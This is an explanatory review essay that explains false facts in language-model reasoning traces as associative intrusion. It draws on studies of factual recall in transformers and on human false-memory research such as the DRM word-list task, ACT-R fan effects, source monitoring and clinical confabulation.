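# Associative intrusion as an explanation of false facts in the reasoning traces of language models

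## What a false fact in a reasoning trace is, and how it is found

Many language models now write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer a question. These traces often contain false statements, most of them plausible and close to the topic. One explanation is associative intrusion, in which the model produces a false item because that item is strongly linked to what the model has just read, recalled or written. The idea comes from research on human memory. People who have just studied a list of related words often recall another related word that was not on the list. Psychologists attribute such errors to activation spreading between linked ideas and to people losing track of where an idea came from.

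*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. "Barack Obama" often appears near "Chicago" in training text, so a model learns a strong link between them. Given the opening "Barack Obama was born in the city of", it may write "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". The same link leads to the right answer when the question is where Obama taught law. The paper's example of a true sentence, that Obama studied in Chicago, is wrong, because his degrees are from New York and Massachusetts.

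*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that models come to write traces. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks for the reasoning, with worked examples or a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write a trace without being asked because of how their developers trained them. Either way, the output has two parts, the trace and the answer, and one can be wrong while the other is right. For example, a model asked who was president of the United States in 2010 might wrongly state in its trace that Obama was born in Chicago and still give the correct answer.

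Grading only a model's final answers misses many of the false facts in its traces. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives an example in which the model correctly answers "Mount Everest", but its trace first places the mountain in Arizona and makes it 3,000 metres tall, then retracts both statements. In traces that ended in correct answers, 25 to 55% of sentences contained a false fact, depending on the model and the questions. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that traces with at least one false fact still led to the right answer 26.4% of the time on one set of questions and 32.2% on another, though traces without false facts did so more often.

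Some faults in a trace are errors of inference rather than false facts, such as miscounting the letters in a word or drawing a bad conclusion from true premises. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) records these errors separately from unsupported premises. It also separates hallucination from deception, which requires evidence of goal-directed concealment; a false sentence alone is not such evidence. Retracted statements are harder to classify. Atmakuru and Goyal point out that the Everest trace is arguably accurate as a whole, although individual sentences in it are not. An inquiry into where false facts come from should count the retracted ones, because the appearance of Arizona in a trace needs explaining whether or not the model withdrew it.

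### Extracting and checking the statements

Gekhman and colleagues sampled 100 traces for each of 1,000 questions in two question sets, and used other models to check them because there were far too many for people to read. First, a model listed the concrete statements in each trace, wording each one so that it made sense alone. A statement such as "The capital of Iceland is Reykjavik" counted, but a bare name, a search plan or a remark about what the user wanted did not. Further passes removed statements that only repeated the question or that gave away its answer. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, using web search, then labeled each remaining statement separately as correct, incorrect, unknown, or unintelligible without more context. The researchers discarded traces that had no facts or had facts the checker could not settle. They called a remaining trace clean if all its facts were correct and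 hallucinated if any were incorrect.

Other groups check only some statements or some traces. Atmakuru and Goyal asked a model to pick out three statements in a trace that looked false, ran a web search on each, and kept one that the search confirmed as false. This costs about $35 for a whole set of questions, but it only finds examples of false facts and cannot measure how often they occur. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) starts from wrong answers. A stronger model finds the step where the trace went wrong, rewrites the false fact as a question, and puts that question to the original model in isolation. The original model then got the fact right for nearly 70% of the faulty traces. This method excludes cases like Everest, where the answer was correct.

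Each step can go wrong. Splitting text into statements seems to be the more reliable step, at least for finished prose. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a test in which two people checked 410 extracted statements against the original text. One statement misreported the text, 13 made no sense out of context, and the extraction had missed three others. That test used finished answers. In a trace, a model may suggest a birthplace, doubt it and drop it, and the extraction prompt that Gekhman and colleagues used gives no instruction about withdrawn statements. "Chicago? No, Honolulu" could therefore yield a false fact, a true one, or both.

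Checking is the weaker step, because the Gemini prompt tells the checker to label a statement incorrect if it finds no evidence. As Yu and colleagues note, failure to find a source does not show that a claim is false. A true but poorly documented detail about a minor local politician can therefore be labelled a hallucination. This mistake happens mainly with obscure subjects, so it biases any comparison of them with famous ones. Gekhman and colleagues checked ten "correct" and ten "incorrect" labels by hand and found no mistakes, but finding no mistakes in ten labels of one kind is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true error rate as high as 26%. Discarding traces with unsettled facts also biases the sample against long traces, which have more chances to contain one.

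A checker can also find the right page and still reach the wrong verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traced the evidence for 293 claims through an automated fact-checker. In one setting, the system judged the evidence insufficient for 34 claims that the evidence did settle. The judging model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It gave no definite verdict on 15 of these, and the system's own validation rules overturned its verdict on the other 18. When the system searched full collections instead of small, hand-picked stores, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. It ran on a fairly small model, so those figures may not apply to Gemini. Still, published rates of false facts are best treated as rough estimates, and comparisons made with the same procedure are more reliable than the rates themselves.

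### How a transformer recalls a fact

To ask why a model wrote "Chicago", researchers also look inside it. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a list of numbers, the representation, for each token's position. The representations pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two updates:

$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

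Here $x^{\ell}$ is the representation after layer $\ell$. The update $a^{\ell}$ comes from attention, which moves information between positions, and $m^{\ell}$ comes from a feed-forward block (MLP), which processes each position separately.

The usual account of factual recall in such a network has three stages and comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). In the prompt about Obama's birthplace, the early layers, mostly through their feed-forward blocks, add information associated with Obama to the representation at the last token of "Barack Obama". In the middle layers, attention carries information to the last position in the prompt, where the next word will appear. The upper layers then extract the attribute that "born in" refers to, which is Honolulu if recall succeeds.

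Geva and colleagues established this by causal intervention, which means changing or blocking part of a model's internal computation to see how its output changes. When they stopped the last position from attending to the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the model's answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt at earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45%, so the relation reaches the last position before the subject does. They also translated the subject's representation back into words, and close to half of the 50 top-ranked words occur in Wikipedia passages about that subject.

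The evidence for these three stages came from two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, and only from prompts that the models completed correctly. The researchers saw the extraction step in about 70% of those. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) found that in two newer models the layers needed for a given fact are often not adjacent, and that most facts have at least one backup route through other layers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found that in models of the Qwen family early attention contributes more to recall than the feed-forward blocks do. The three stages still hold, but only as a rough outline. All of these experiments also used single short prompts, whereas in a reasoning trace the name Obama may occur a dozen times with a page of the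 model's own text in between.

Even this rough account shows how recall could produce a falsehood. A representation containing many facts about Obama would include both Honolulu and Chicago, and the last stage has to extract the one that fits. If it extracts Chicago, recall has run normally but produced a false result. Cheang and colleagues call this an associated hallucination, to distinguish it from an unassociated one, which depends little on what the model has learned about the subject.

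If the two kinds of error differ inside the model, a probe might detect the difference. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states, using labeled examples, to predict a property such as whether a statement is true. The common score for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a probe that predicts truth, AUROC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. A high score shows that the internal states contain the information or something correlated with it, such as how famous the subject is. Testing whether the model uses that information requires causal interventions.

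### The word "confabulation"

Researchers mostly call false facts hallucinations. Some prefer "confabulation", a term from neurology, but they disagree about its meaning. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes clinical confabulation as "the generation of false memories without intention to deceive". The mildest of its four types is an intrusion in a memory test. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a patient with frontal brain damage, who correctly says that he is married with four children but says that his thirty-year marriage has lasted four months. When asked how he could have four children so soon, he says that they were adopted. This is also false, and he believes this too.

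Two machine learning definitions of "confabulation" are nearly opposite. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses the word only for claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Its example is a model that names the target of the drug sotorasib correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) define a confabulation as a confident error that persists however one rephrases the question. The sotorasib error does not meet this second definition, because the model answers correctly on some runs.

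Here a confabulated fact is any false statement about the world that a model makes as if recalling it, with no intent to deceive. This is close to Talland's early definition, a "false verbal statement about facts", which *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* quotes. Using the narrower definitions would settle part of the dispute in advance. A model with a strong link to Chicago may give that answer on every run, and the first definition would then exclude it. The second would exclude errors by a model that has stored Honolulu and sometimes produces it.

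The wide definition also has a drawback, because a count of false facts includes only the errors of a process that may also produce many of the correct answers. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* argues that a confabulation can be accurate, and *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* agrees, because the same process may yield a true result or a false one. Obama's link to Chicago, for example, gives a right answer about his career and a wrong one about his birthplace.

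### Written reasoning and hidden computation

A trace is text that the model generated, and Yu and colleagues stress that it need not be a transcript of the computation behind the answer. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) therefore treat validity (whether the steps are sound) and faithfulness (whether the trace reflects what the model relied on) as separate things to measure. Part of the benefit of a trace does not depend on its words. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini's traces with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, accuracy was still higher than with no reasoning at all, rising from 20.6% to 26.2% on one question set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Real traces helped more over repeated attempts, so their content also matters.

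When a trace contains the false claim that Obama was born in Chicago and the answer repeats it, the claim may have caused the answer, or the same hidden computation may have produced both. We cannot tell which happened by reading the trace, but we might by editing the sentence and running the model again.

There are three possible explanations for the Chicago sentence. The first is that the words already in the trace activate whatever is strongly linked to them, and the model produces Chicago because it is more strongly activated than Honolulu. The second is that the model offered Chicago as a guess some lines earlier, then failed to keep track of the statement's source and treated it as an established fact. The third is that the model either has no birthplace stored and guesses a likely city, or has Honolulu stored and fails to select it.

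## How people come to recall things that never happened

Experiments with word lists led researchers to propose that linked words activate a false item and that people then lose track of where it came from. The best known of these experiments is the DRM task, named after the psychologists James Deese, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott.

### The word-list experiment

A person listens to a list of words read at a steady pace, such as bed, rest, awake, tired, dream, wake, snooze, blanket, doze, slumber, snore, nap, peace, yawn and drowsy. The person is then asked to write down as many of the words as possible, in any order, without guessing. After several such lists, the person takes a recognition test, seeing words one at a time and marking each as "old" (it was on a list) or "new". Nearly all the words above are related to "sleep", which was not on the list. "Sleep" is the critical lure,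 and the experiment measures how often people recall or recognise it anyway.

Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, reported two experiments of this kind. In the first, students heard six lists of 12 words and recalled the critical lure 40% of the time, compared with 65% for the words they had heard. On a later recognition test, they marked 84% of the lures and 86% of the studied words as heard before.

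The second experiment used a larger set of 15-word lists, and false recall rose to 55%. The students recalled some lists straight after hearing them and did arithmetic after others. They later recognised 81% of the lures and 79% of the studied words from the lists they had recalled, compared with 72% and 65% from the lists followed by arithmetic. Recalling a list therefore made students more likely to recognise both its lure and its studied words. The students accepted only 16% of lures from lists they had never heard, so they were not saying "old" to any familiar word.

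Participants also had to say whether they remembered the moment of hearing each word or only knew that it had been on a list. After recalling a list, they said they remembered hearing 58% of the lures and 57% of the words that were really on it, so they probably did not think they were guessing.

The effect is easy to reproduce. *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm* (Coane, McBride and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which it appeared in many languages and age groups, after as few as four or five related words, and even in people who had done the task before. Researchers have since given lists of related words to language models.

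### What predicts a false recall

Some lists cause false recall far more often than others, although psychologists build them all from the words that people most often say when they hear the lure. The list for "sweet" led 54% of people to recall "sweet", but the list for "bitter" led only 1% to recall "bitter". Deese had already found such differences among his 36 lists in 1959. The list for "needle" produced the lure 42% of the time, and the list for "butterfly" never did.

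Deese found that the difference depended mostly on backward associative strength (BAS). To measure it, psychologists give a separate group of people each list word and ask for the first word that comes to mind. The BAS of a list is the average share of people who answer with the lure:

$$\text{BAS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} P(\text{lure} \mid \text{word}_k)$$

Here $n$ is the number of words on the list, and $P(\text{lure} \mid \text{word}_k)$ is the share of people who say the lure when they hear word $k$. For example, 73% of people say "sleep" when they hear "nap", 64% when they hear "bed", and none when they hear "peace". The average for the whole list is 0.43. Across Deese's lists, the correlation between BAS and false recall was 0.87.

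The direction of the link matters. "Nap" very often makes people think of "sleep", but in the same norms nobody who heard "sleep" answered "nap". Psychologists call the link from the lure to the list words forward associative strength.

In 2001 Roediger, McDermott and two colleagues published a regression analysis of 55 lists, which estimated how much each of seven factors added while holding the others constant. The factors were the length, frequency and concreteness of the lure; the backward and forward strengths; the number of links among the list words; and how many list words people correctly recalled.

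Backward strength was the best predictor of false recall, with a correlation of 0.73. Correct recall was the next best, with a correlation of −0.43. The better people remembered the real words of a list, the less often they recalled its lure. People also recalled longer lures less often, but length added nothing to the prediction once the other factors were included, and the remaining four factors had no reliable effect. The seven factors accounted for 68% of the variation between lists. Because the false recall rates contain some chance variation, this is about 84% of what any set of factors could have explained. For false recognition, the same two factors were the best predictors, but correct recall was the stronger, and the analysis explained only 48% of the variation.

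A few of the lists show both how well BAS works and where it fails:

| Critical lure | Backward associative strength | False recall |
|---|---|---|
| sleep | 0.43 | over 60% |
| doctor | 0.25 | over 60% |
| king | 0.23 | 10% |
| fruit | 0.20 | 20% |
| butterfly | 0.05 | 1% |
| bitter | 0.01 | 1% |

"Doctor" and "king" have almost the same backward strength, yet people recalled "doctor" at least six times as often. Nobody has a good explanation for "king". The finding about forward strength also needs some caution, because every list consisted of words that the lure brings to mind. Forward strength therefore varied little from list to list and was unlikely to predict anything.

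Lists that people remembered well produced less false recall, which is harder to explain by association alone. If each word people recalled made them more likely to recall the lure, these lists should have produced more. Good memory for the real words therefore seems to help people avoid recalling the lure.

### Spreading activation and the fan effect

Spreading activation is the usual explanation of why "sleep" comes to mind at all. Collins and Loftus described it in *A Spreading-Activation Theory of Semantic Processing* (1975), building on a theory that Ross Quillian had designed for computer simulations of memory. In their theory, concepts are nodes in a network, connected by links of different strengths. Thinking of one concept activates its node, and some of that activation passes along the links to other nodes. When someone decides whether a canary is an animal, activation spreads from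 both "canary" and "animal" until the two paths meet.

The theory also explains priming, in which people recognise a word faster after reading a related one. "Lion" leaves some activation on "tiger", so "tiger" needs less additional activation when it appears. In the DRM task, "bed", "nap" and "snore" each pass some activation to "sleep". These amounts add up, so "sleep" can become as active as a word people heard.

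Psychologists needed numbers to test such an account in detail. John Anderson's ACT-R, a theory of human thinking in the form of a computer program, gives each item in memory an activation value:

$$A_i = B_i + \sum_j W_j S_{ji}$$

The more items a cue has links to, the weaker each of those links is:

$$S_{ji} = S - \ln(\text{fan}_j)$$

- $A_i$ is the total activation of item $i$, such as the fact that Obama was born in Honolulu. Higher activation makes retrieval faster and more likely.
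- $B_i$ is the item's base level, which rises with how often and how recently the person has used it.
- $j$ is a cue that the person is attending to, such as "Obama".
- $W_j$ is the share of attention that cue $j$ receives.
- $S_{ji}$ is the strength of the link from cue $j$ to item $i$. It is zero if they have no link.
- $S$ is a constant that sets the maximum strength of a link.
- $\text{fan}_j$ is the number of items that have a link to cue $j$, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm.

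Suppose someone knows that Obama was born in Honolulu and that he taught in Chicago, and has to name his birthplace. The numbers here are invented. Let $S$ be 3, and let the cues "Obama" and "birthplace" each receive half of the attention. "Obama" has links to eight facts and "birthplace" to four. The Honolulu fact has a base level of 0.5, and the Chicago fact has a higher one of 1.2 because the person has used it more often.

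The link from "Obama" to either fact has a strength of $3 - \ln 8 = 0.92$, and half of that is 0.46. The link from "birthplace" to the Honolulu fact has a strength of $3 - \ln 4 = 1.61$, and half of that is 0.81. "Birthplace" has no link to the Chicago fact. The totals are therefore:

$$A_{\text{Honolulu}} = 0.5 + 0.46 + 0.81 = 1.77$$

$$A_{\text{Chicago}} = 1.2 + 0.46 + 0 = 1.66$$

Honolulu wins, but only narrowly. Changing the fan of one cue at a time gives these results:

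| Case | Honolulu | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.77 | 1.66 |
| "Obama" has links to 16 facts instead of 8 | 1.42 | 1.31 |
| "Birthplace" has links to 8 facts instead of 4 | 1.42 | 1.66 |

The second row shows the fan effect. When a person knows more facts about Obama, the activation from his name divides among more of them, so each receives less. In ACT-R the time to retrieve a fact is proportional to $e^{-A_i}$, so the 0.35 drop in activation in this row makes retrieval take about 1.4 times as long.

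Anderson demonstrated the effect in 1974. People memorised sentences such as "The hippie is in the park". Each person and each place appeared in one, two or three of the sentences. People later took about a quarter of a second longer to verify a sentence if its person and place each appeared in three sentences than if each appeared in only one.

The third row shows how a false recall might arise. "Obama" is linked to both facts, so its fan weakens both equally and doesn't change which is stronger. Only "birthplace" favours Honolulu, and when that cue weakens, the more familiar Chicago becomes the stronger fact. On this account, knowing many facts about a person makes recall of each one slower or more likely to fail, while mix-ups depend on how well the rest of the question distinguishes the right fact from the others. The basic version of ACT-R considers only facts that fit the request, so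 a mix-up also requires a rule called partial matching, which allows the recall of facts that nearly fit.

The fan effect, in which knowing more facts about something slows recall of each one, has limits. Experts know many facts about their own field, yet they are not the slowest people to answer questions about it. Smith, Adams and Schorr found in 1978 that the slowing largely disappeared when the facts about a person fitted a single theme, such as the launching of a ship. Gabriel Radvansky and others have also questioned how general the effect is. It is most reliable for unrelated facts that people have just memorised, which are not much like what most people know about a former president.

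### Judging where a memory came from

Spreading activation can explain why "sleep" comes to mind, but a person may think of a word without believing that it was on the list. Psychologists explain the belief by source monitoring. In 1981 Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye described reality monitoring, which is telling what one perceived from what one only thought or imagined. In 1993 Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay extended the account to all judgements about where a memory came from, such as which of two friends told a story, or whether one said something aloud or only meant to.

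According to this account, memories carry no label that names their source. People infer the source from the features of the memory:

- **Perceptual detail**, such as the sound of a voice or the colour of a word.
- **Context**, such as the place and time, and what came before and after.
- **Meaning and emotion**, such as what the event was about and how it felt.
- **Traces of mental work**, such as the effort of searching for a word, picturing a scene or drawing a conclusion.

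Memories of real events usually have more perceptual detail and context than memories of one's own thoughts, which usually have more traces of mental work. Most of the time, people judge quickly which kind a memory is from their overall impression of it. Sometimes they reason about it. For example, a person who clearly remembers a conversation in Paris may realise that it must have been a dream, because neither speaker has ever been there.

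The judgement fails when the usual features mislead. Vivid imagination can give a thought as much perceptual detail as a real event. Someone who was distracted may have stored too little detail to tell the two apart, and someone in a hurry may accept a memory only because it feels familiar. Thoughts that come without effort are also easy to mistake for real events, because they leave few traces of mental work. Johnson and Raye found in 1981 that when people wrongly recognised a new word, they tended to credit it to another person rather than themselves. If "sleep" comes to mind automatically while someone is listening to "bed" and "nap", the memory will later contain little to show that it was only a thought.

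A false memory of a lure can include sensory details, which normally mark a real memory. Tringali and Huff (2025), in *Critical lure source details are "correctly" attributed to both directly related and mediated lists*, describe a 2002 experiment by Hicks and Hancock. A man read half of each list and a woman read the other half, and one of them read all the words strongly linked to the lure. People who falsely remembered the lure tended to say they had heard it in that reader's voice.

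### Activation-monitoring theory

Roediger, McDermott and their colleagues combined the two accounts in activation-monitoring theory. Activation spreads from the list words to the lure and makes an error more likely, but a person can still reject "sleep" by working out that they only thought of it. This check is called monitoring, and false recall occurs when activation is strong and monitoring fails.

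The theory explains both main results of the regression. Backward strength raises false recall because it determines how much activation reaches the lure. Correct recall lowers false recall because people who remember the real words in detail can compare the lure with them, and a memory of "sleep" is less convincing beside a clear memory of hearing "snooze".

Each half of the theory also has separate support. False memories occur even when people are doing something else while they study the list, or don't know that they will need to remember it, so the activation seems to be largely automatic. Monitoring takes effort, and it declines with age and with Alzheimer's disease. In a 1999 study that Roediger and McDermott co-authored, older adults and people with Alzheimer's recalled fewer of the real words than young adults did, but no fewer of the lures. Their associations still worked, but they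 were less able to check the results.

If monitoring matters, warnings should help, and they do when they come early enough. Coane and colleagues report that people who learn about the illusion before they hear the lists make fewer errors, though they still make some. *The modality effect in false recognition* suggests that people may think of the lure during study, notice that it was not presented, and so be able to reject it later. A warning given only after the lists helps much less, possibly because any sign that "sleep" was only a thought is gone by then.

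Telling people to think carefully about sources during a test does not reliably prevent false memories. In 2001 Hicks and Marsh asked people whether each word had come from outside or from their own thoughts, and false recognition went up. The question does not give people the information they lack, and it may encourage them to accept a word as old because they then have to decide only where it came from.

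Making the real words more memorable works better. When Israel and Schacter showed people a picture with each word, false recognition fell. People who have seen pictures can expect to remember one, so they can reject "sleep" when no picture comes to mind. Psychologists call this rule the distinctiveness heuristic, and *Strategic Processes In False Recognition Memory* places it among the monitoring processes of activation-monitoring theory. Reading a list instead of hearing it can have a similar but weaker effect, at least when the test is also written. Such methods reduce the illusion but don't remove it, according to Coane and colleagues' summary.

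These results count against the idea that people who recall lures are only guessing. In 1999 Miller and Wolford proposed that people notice the theme of a list and then accept any word that fits it well. If so, telling people about the lures and discouraging them from guessing should greatly reduce the errors, even after they have heard the lists, but it does not. People also report details of hearing the lure, such as the reader's voice. Some errors may still be guesses, but a general willingness to guess does not explain the pattern.

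A weakness of activation-monitoring theory is that it can explain either a rise or a fall in errors once the result is known, because activation raises errors and monitoring lowers them. The theory is most convincing when researchers separate the two, for example by estimating activation from word-association norms and altering monitoring by changing only the warning participants receive.

### The case for gist

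The main rival is Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory. On this theory, people store two records of an experience at once. The verbatim trace holds exact details, such as the words and how they sounded. The gist trace holds the general meaning, such as "words about sleeping". The lure fits the gist, so people who rely on gist will accept it. A clear verbatim trace helps people reject it.

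The best evidence for this theory comes from testing memory after a delay. Exact details fade faster than gist, so false memories should outlast true ones. Several studies have found this pattern over weeks and months, but others have not. Activation explains such lasting errors less naturally because it fades quickly. Supporters of the activation account have to add that the lure, once active, left a lasting memory.

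Words with two meanings offer another test of activation theory against gist theory. The lure "right" can follow from "wrong" and "correct", or from "left" and "starboard". The theme is easier to notice when all the words for one meaning come first than when the two meanings alternate, but the associations with "right" are the same in either order. Hutchison and Balota found in 2005 that the order made no difference on an immediate test, as activation theory predicts. Huff and colleagues found in 2015 that the grouped lists produced more false memories after a delay, as gist theory predicts. Both processes may contribute, with gist becoming more important over time.

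Gist theory also lacks an independent measure of how much gist a list contains, so it is hard to say in advance why the "sweet" list should have more than the "bitter" list. Backward strength could serve as the measure, but then the two theories would make the same predictions about these lists.

To tell the theories apart, psychologists devised lists of words that are indirectly associated with a lure but share no common theme. One list for the lure "black" includes "meow", "day" and "basement". "Meow" suggests "cat", "day" suggests "night" and "basement" suggests "bottom". Each of those connecting words suggests "black", but none of them appears in the list. Although the list has no obvious gist to mislead people, they should still falsely remember "black" if activation can travel two steps.

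Tringali and Huff gave 91 students six ordinary and six indirect lists, each in red or blue type. The students then said whether each test word had been red, blue or new. They falsely recognised 75% of the lures from ordinary lists and 53% of those from indirect lists. They also falsely recognised 44% of control words, which came from lists they had not seen. They gave 30% of the lures from indirect lists their list's colour and 23% the other colour.

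This supports activation, but the effect is modest. False recognition after indirect lists was nine points above the rate for control words, compared with 31 points for ordinary lists. The evidence from colour is weaker still. Students gave the right colour for an average of 52.5% of the lures they falsely recognised from indirect lists, against 50% by chance. Each list was also in a single colour, so a student who vaguely linked a word to a list could have worked out its colour. Ordinary lists produced higher rates on both measures, and Tringali and Huff accept that this may be partly because the words in those lists share a theme.

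An earlier experiment by Huff and colleagues (2012) gives stronger support for activation. After studying a list, some people had to guess its missing word, and others had to recall the list while trying to avoid that word. Compared with simple recall, both tasks reduced later false recognition for ordinary lists but increased it for indirect lists. People can easily work out that the missing word is "sleep" and then watch for it, but they can rarely work out "black" from "meow" and "basement", and trying seems to activate it more. Gist theory does not readily explain this increase, because trying to guess the word does not give the list a theme.

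According to a third type of theory, global matching, people compare a test word with everything they have stored and accept it if the overall similarity is high enough. This could also explain some of the results with indirect lists, since words like "faucet" and "river" have water in common. Coane and colleagues conclude that none of the three theories easily explains every result, so the indirect lists show only that false memories don't require a theme.

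### The Moses illusion

In the DRM task people are wrong about what they heard a few minutes earlier, whereas the Moses illusion is an error about facts they have known for years. In 1981 Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that Noah built the Ark. They had read the question aloud before answering, so they had not skipped the name.

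The error depends on how closely the wrong name is related to the right one. Few people accept the question if it mentions Nixon instead of Moses. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures with a story about water, and the rest of the question points strongly to the Ark. Lynne Reder and Gail Kusbit tested several explanations in 1991 and concluded that people take in the name and have the right fact in memory, but accept an incomplete match between the two. Partial matching in ACT-R works on the same principle. Requiring a perfect match would make ordinary conversation very difficult, because people often use slightly wrong words.

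People who answer "two" fail to reject a false name supplied in the question, whereas people in the DRM task produce the false item themselves. The illusion is therefore better evidence about checking than about why false items come to mind. It shows that people can have the right fact in memory, and even use it to answer the question, without noticing the contradiction.

Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh found in 2010 that people who overlooked a false detail in a question were more likely to give that detail as an answer later.

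### Source failure in clinical confabulation

Patients who confabulate after brain damage make much larger errors than people in these experiments, and researchers disagree about how much of this is due to failures of source monitoring. Johnson and her colleagues see confabulation as an extreme form of such failure, in which the patient recalls a dream, a television programme or an event from another decade and takes it for something that happened last week.

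The neurologist Armin Schnider proposes a narrower failure, in which some patients lose the healthy person's ability to sense quickly whether a memory has anything to do with the present. He showed patients a series of pictures and asked them to point out any that appeared twice. He then showed the same pictures again as a new series. Patients who acted on their confabulations often recognised a picture from the earlier series and wrongly marked it as a repeat within the new one.

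Morris Moscovitch and others put more weight on retrieval. To recall something difficult, a person has to choose good cues, search with them and check what comes back. Damage to the frontal lobes can disrupt all of these steps. Moscovitch and Brenda Melo reported in 1997 that their patients confabulated about historical events as well as about their own lives. A theory that deals only with misplaced personal memories would not explain the historical errors.

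Source failure alone probably does not explain this kind of confabulation. Many people with poor source memory, including many healthy older adults, never confabulate in this way. Source failure also does not explain where the false content comes from. Henry, for example, said that his four children were adopted. A failure to monitor the source might explain why he believed this once he had said it, but not why he thought of adoption. A misplaced memory could explain that only if he had once known a family with adopted children. He seems to have produced the answer because he needed one that fitted a four-month marriage.

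## The first view: false facts are associations activated by the trace

Every sentence in a reasoning trace can act as a cue for the next one. In a trace about Barack Obama, mentioning his childhood school in Hawaii can make it easier for the model to produce "Honolulu", while mentioning his law lectures and his years in the Illinois Senate can make it easier to produce "Chicago". On the activation view, both effects come from the same process, and a false fact appears when the text so far happens to favour a wrong association. Experiments on traces support the claim that this process helps models recall correct facts, but most of the evidence that it causes false ones comes from prompts that researchers wrote themselves.

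### How related facts help a model to recall the right one

Gekhman and colleagues found that writing out a trace helps models answer questions such as "Who is the author of this book?", even though such questions have no steps to work through. They explain part of the benefit by factual priming, in which stating related facts makes the right answer easier to produce. They cite Collins and Loftus's theory of spreading activation as the human counterpart.

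The researchers tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can each answer with reasoning on or off and have the same stored knowledge in both modes. The questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a varied set of factual questions, and from four EntityQuestions templates, which ask for a thing's author, manufacturer or record label, or for a person's spouse. They mainly measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, for values of $k$ up to 100, and nearly doubled it in some cases. Questions that SimpleQA-Verified marks as needing several steps or some reasoning did not benefit more than the others, although few questions are marked this way.

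Some of this gain does not come from facts, since traces that only repeated "Let me think." also helped Gemini-2.5-Flash. A single "Let me think." helped less than many repetitions, so the benefit depends on the extra computation and not only on switching to reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

To measure what the facts add, Gekhman and colleagues extracted a list of facts from each trace, leaving out statements that gave the answer away, and ran the model again with only that list. In one version they turned reasoning off and supplied the list as background. In the other they left reasoning on and replaced the trace with the list. Each version had a control that used meaningless text of about the same length. The list clearly beat the control in both versions, and on EntityQuestions the list that replaced the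 trace did as well as the full trace. They also tried a stricter filter that removed every fact that mentioned the answer at all. With reasoning off, the stricter list helped less than the original but still beat the control.

One of their examples is the question "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" Without reasoning, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrongly answers "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it lists ten kings and correctly answers Birendra. The researchers then switched reasoning off and gave the model the facts from its reasoning, except the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. It still answered correctly. When they gave it filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

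The example of the kings may not show activation. Listing them could help the model by giving it a sequence to continue, just as a person can find the tenth month by reciting the first nine. The results across whole question sets are better evidence of activation, because most of those questions do not ask for a place in a list.

The facts also help less on a single attempt than over many. With real traces, Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy was 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, on slightly smaller sets of the same questions. Both figures are less than two points above its accuracy with filler, so filler alone produced most of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy. Priming mainly raises pass@k at higher values of $k$, which means that it sometimes lets the model produce a hard answer without making that its usual answer.

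Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, turned priming into a training method. They trained a model to write facts that connect a question to its answer, and rewarded it when a second, unchanged model answered correctly after reading those facts. On one set of multi-step questions, with no documents provided, accuracy was 30.0% after this training and 24.2% without it. In a version where the model also saw some retrieved facts, a judge model attributed at least 80% of what it added to its own weights. However, the method rewards any statement that leads to a right answer, including one that just gives the answer. The experiment therefore shows that models store more than they usually retrieve, but is weaker evidence that neighbouring facts cause the retrieval.

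### False facts and the answers that follow them

If recalling true related facts helps a model answer a question, recalling false ones might hurt. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the clean traces that Gekhman and colleagues checked led to the right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces containing a false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Question difficulty alone could produce these gaps, because a model that knows little about a subject will make more false statements about it and give more wrong answers.

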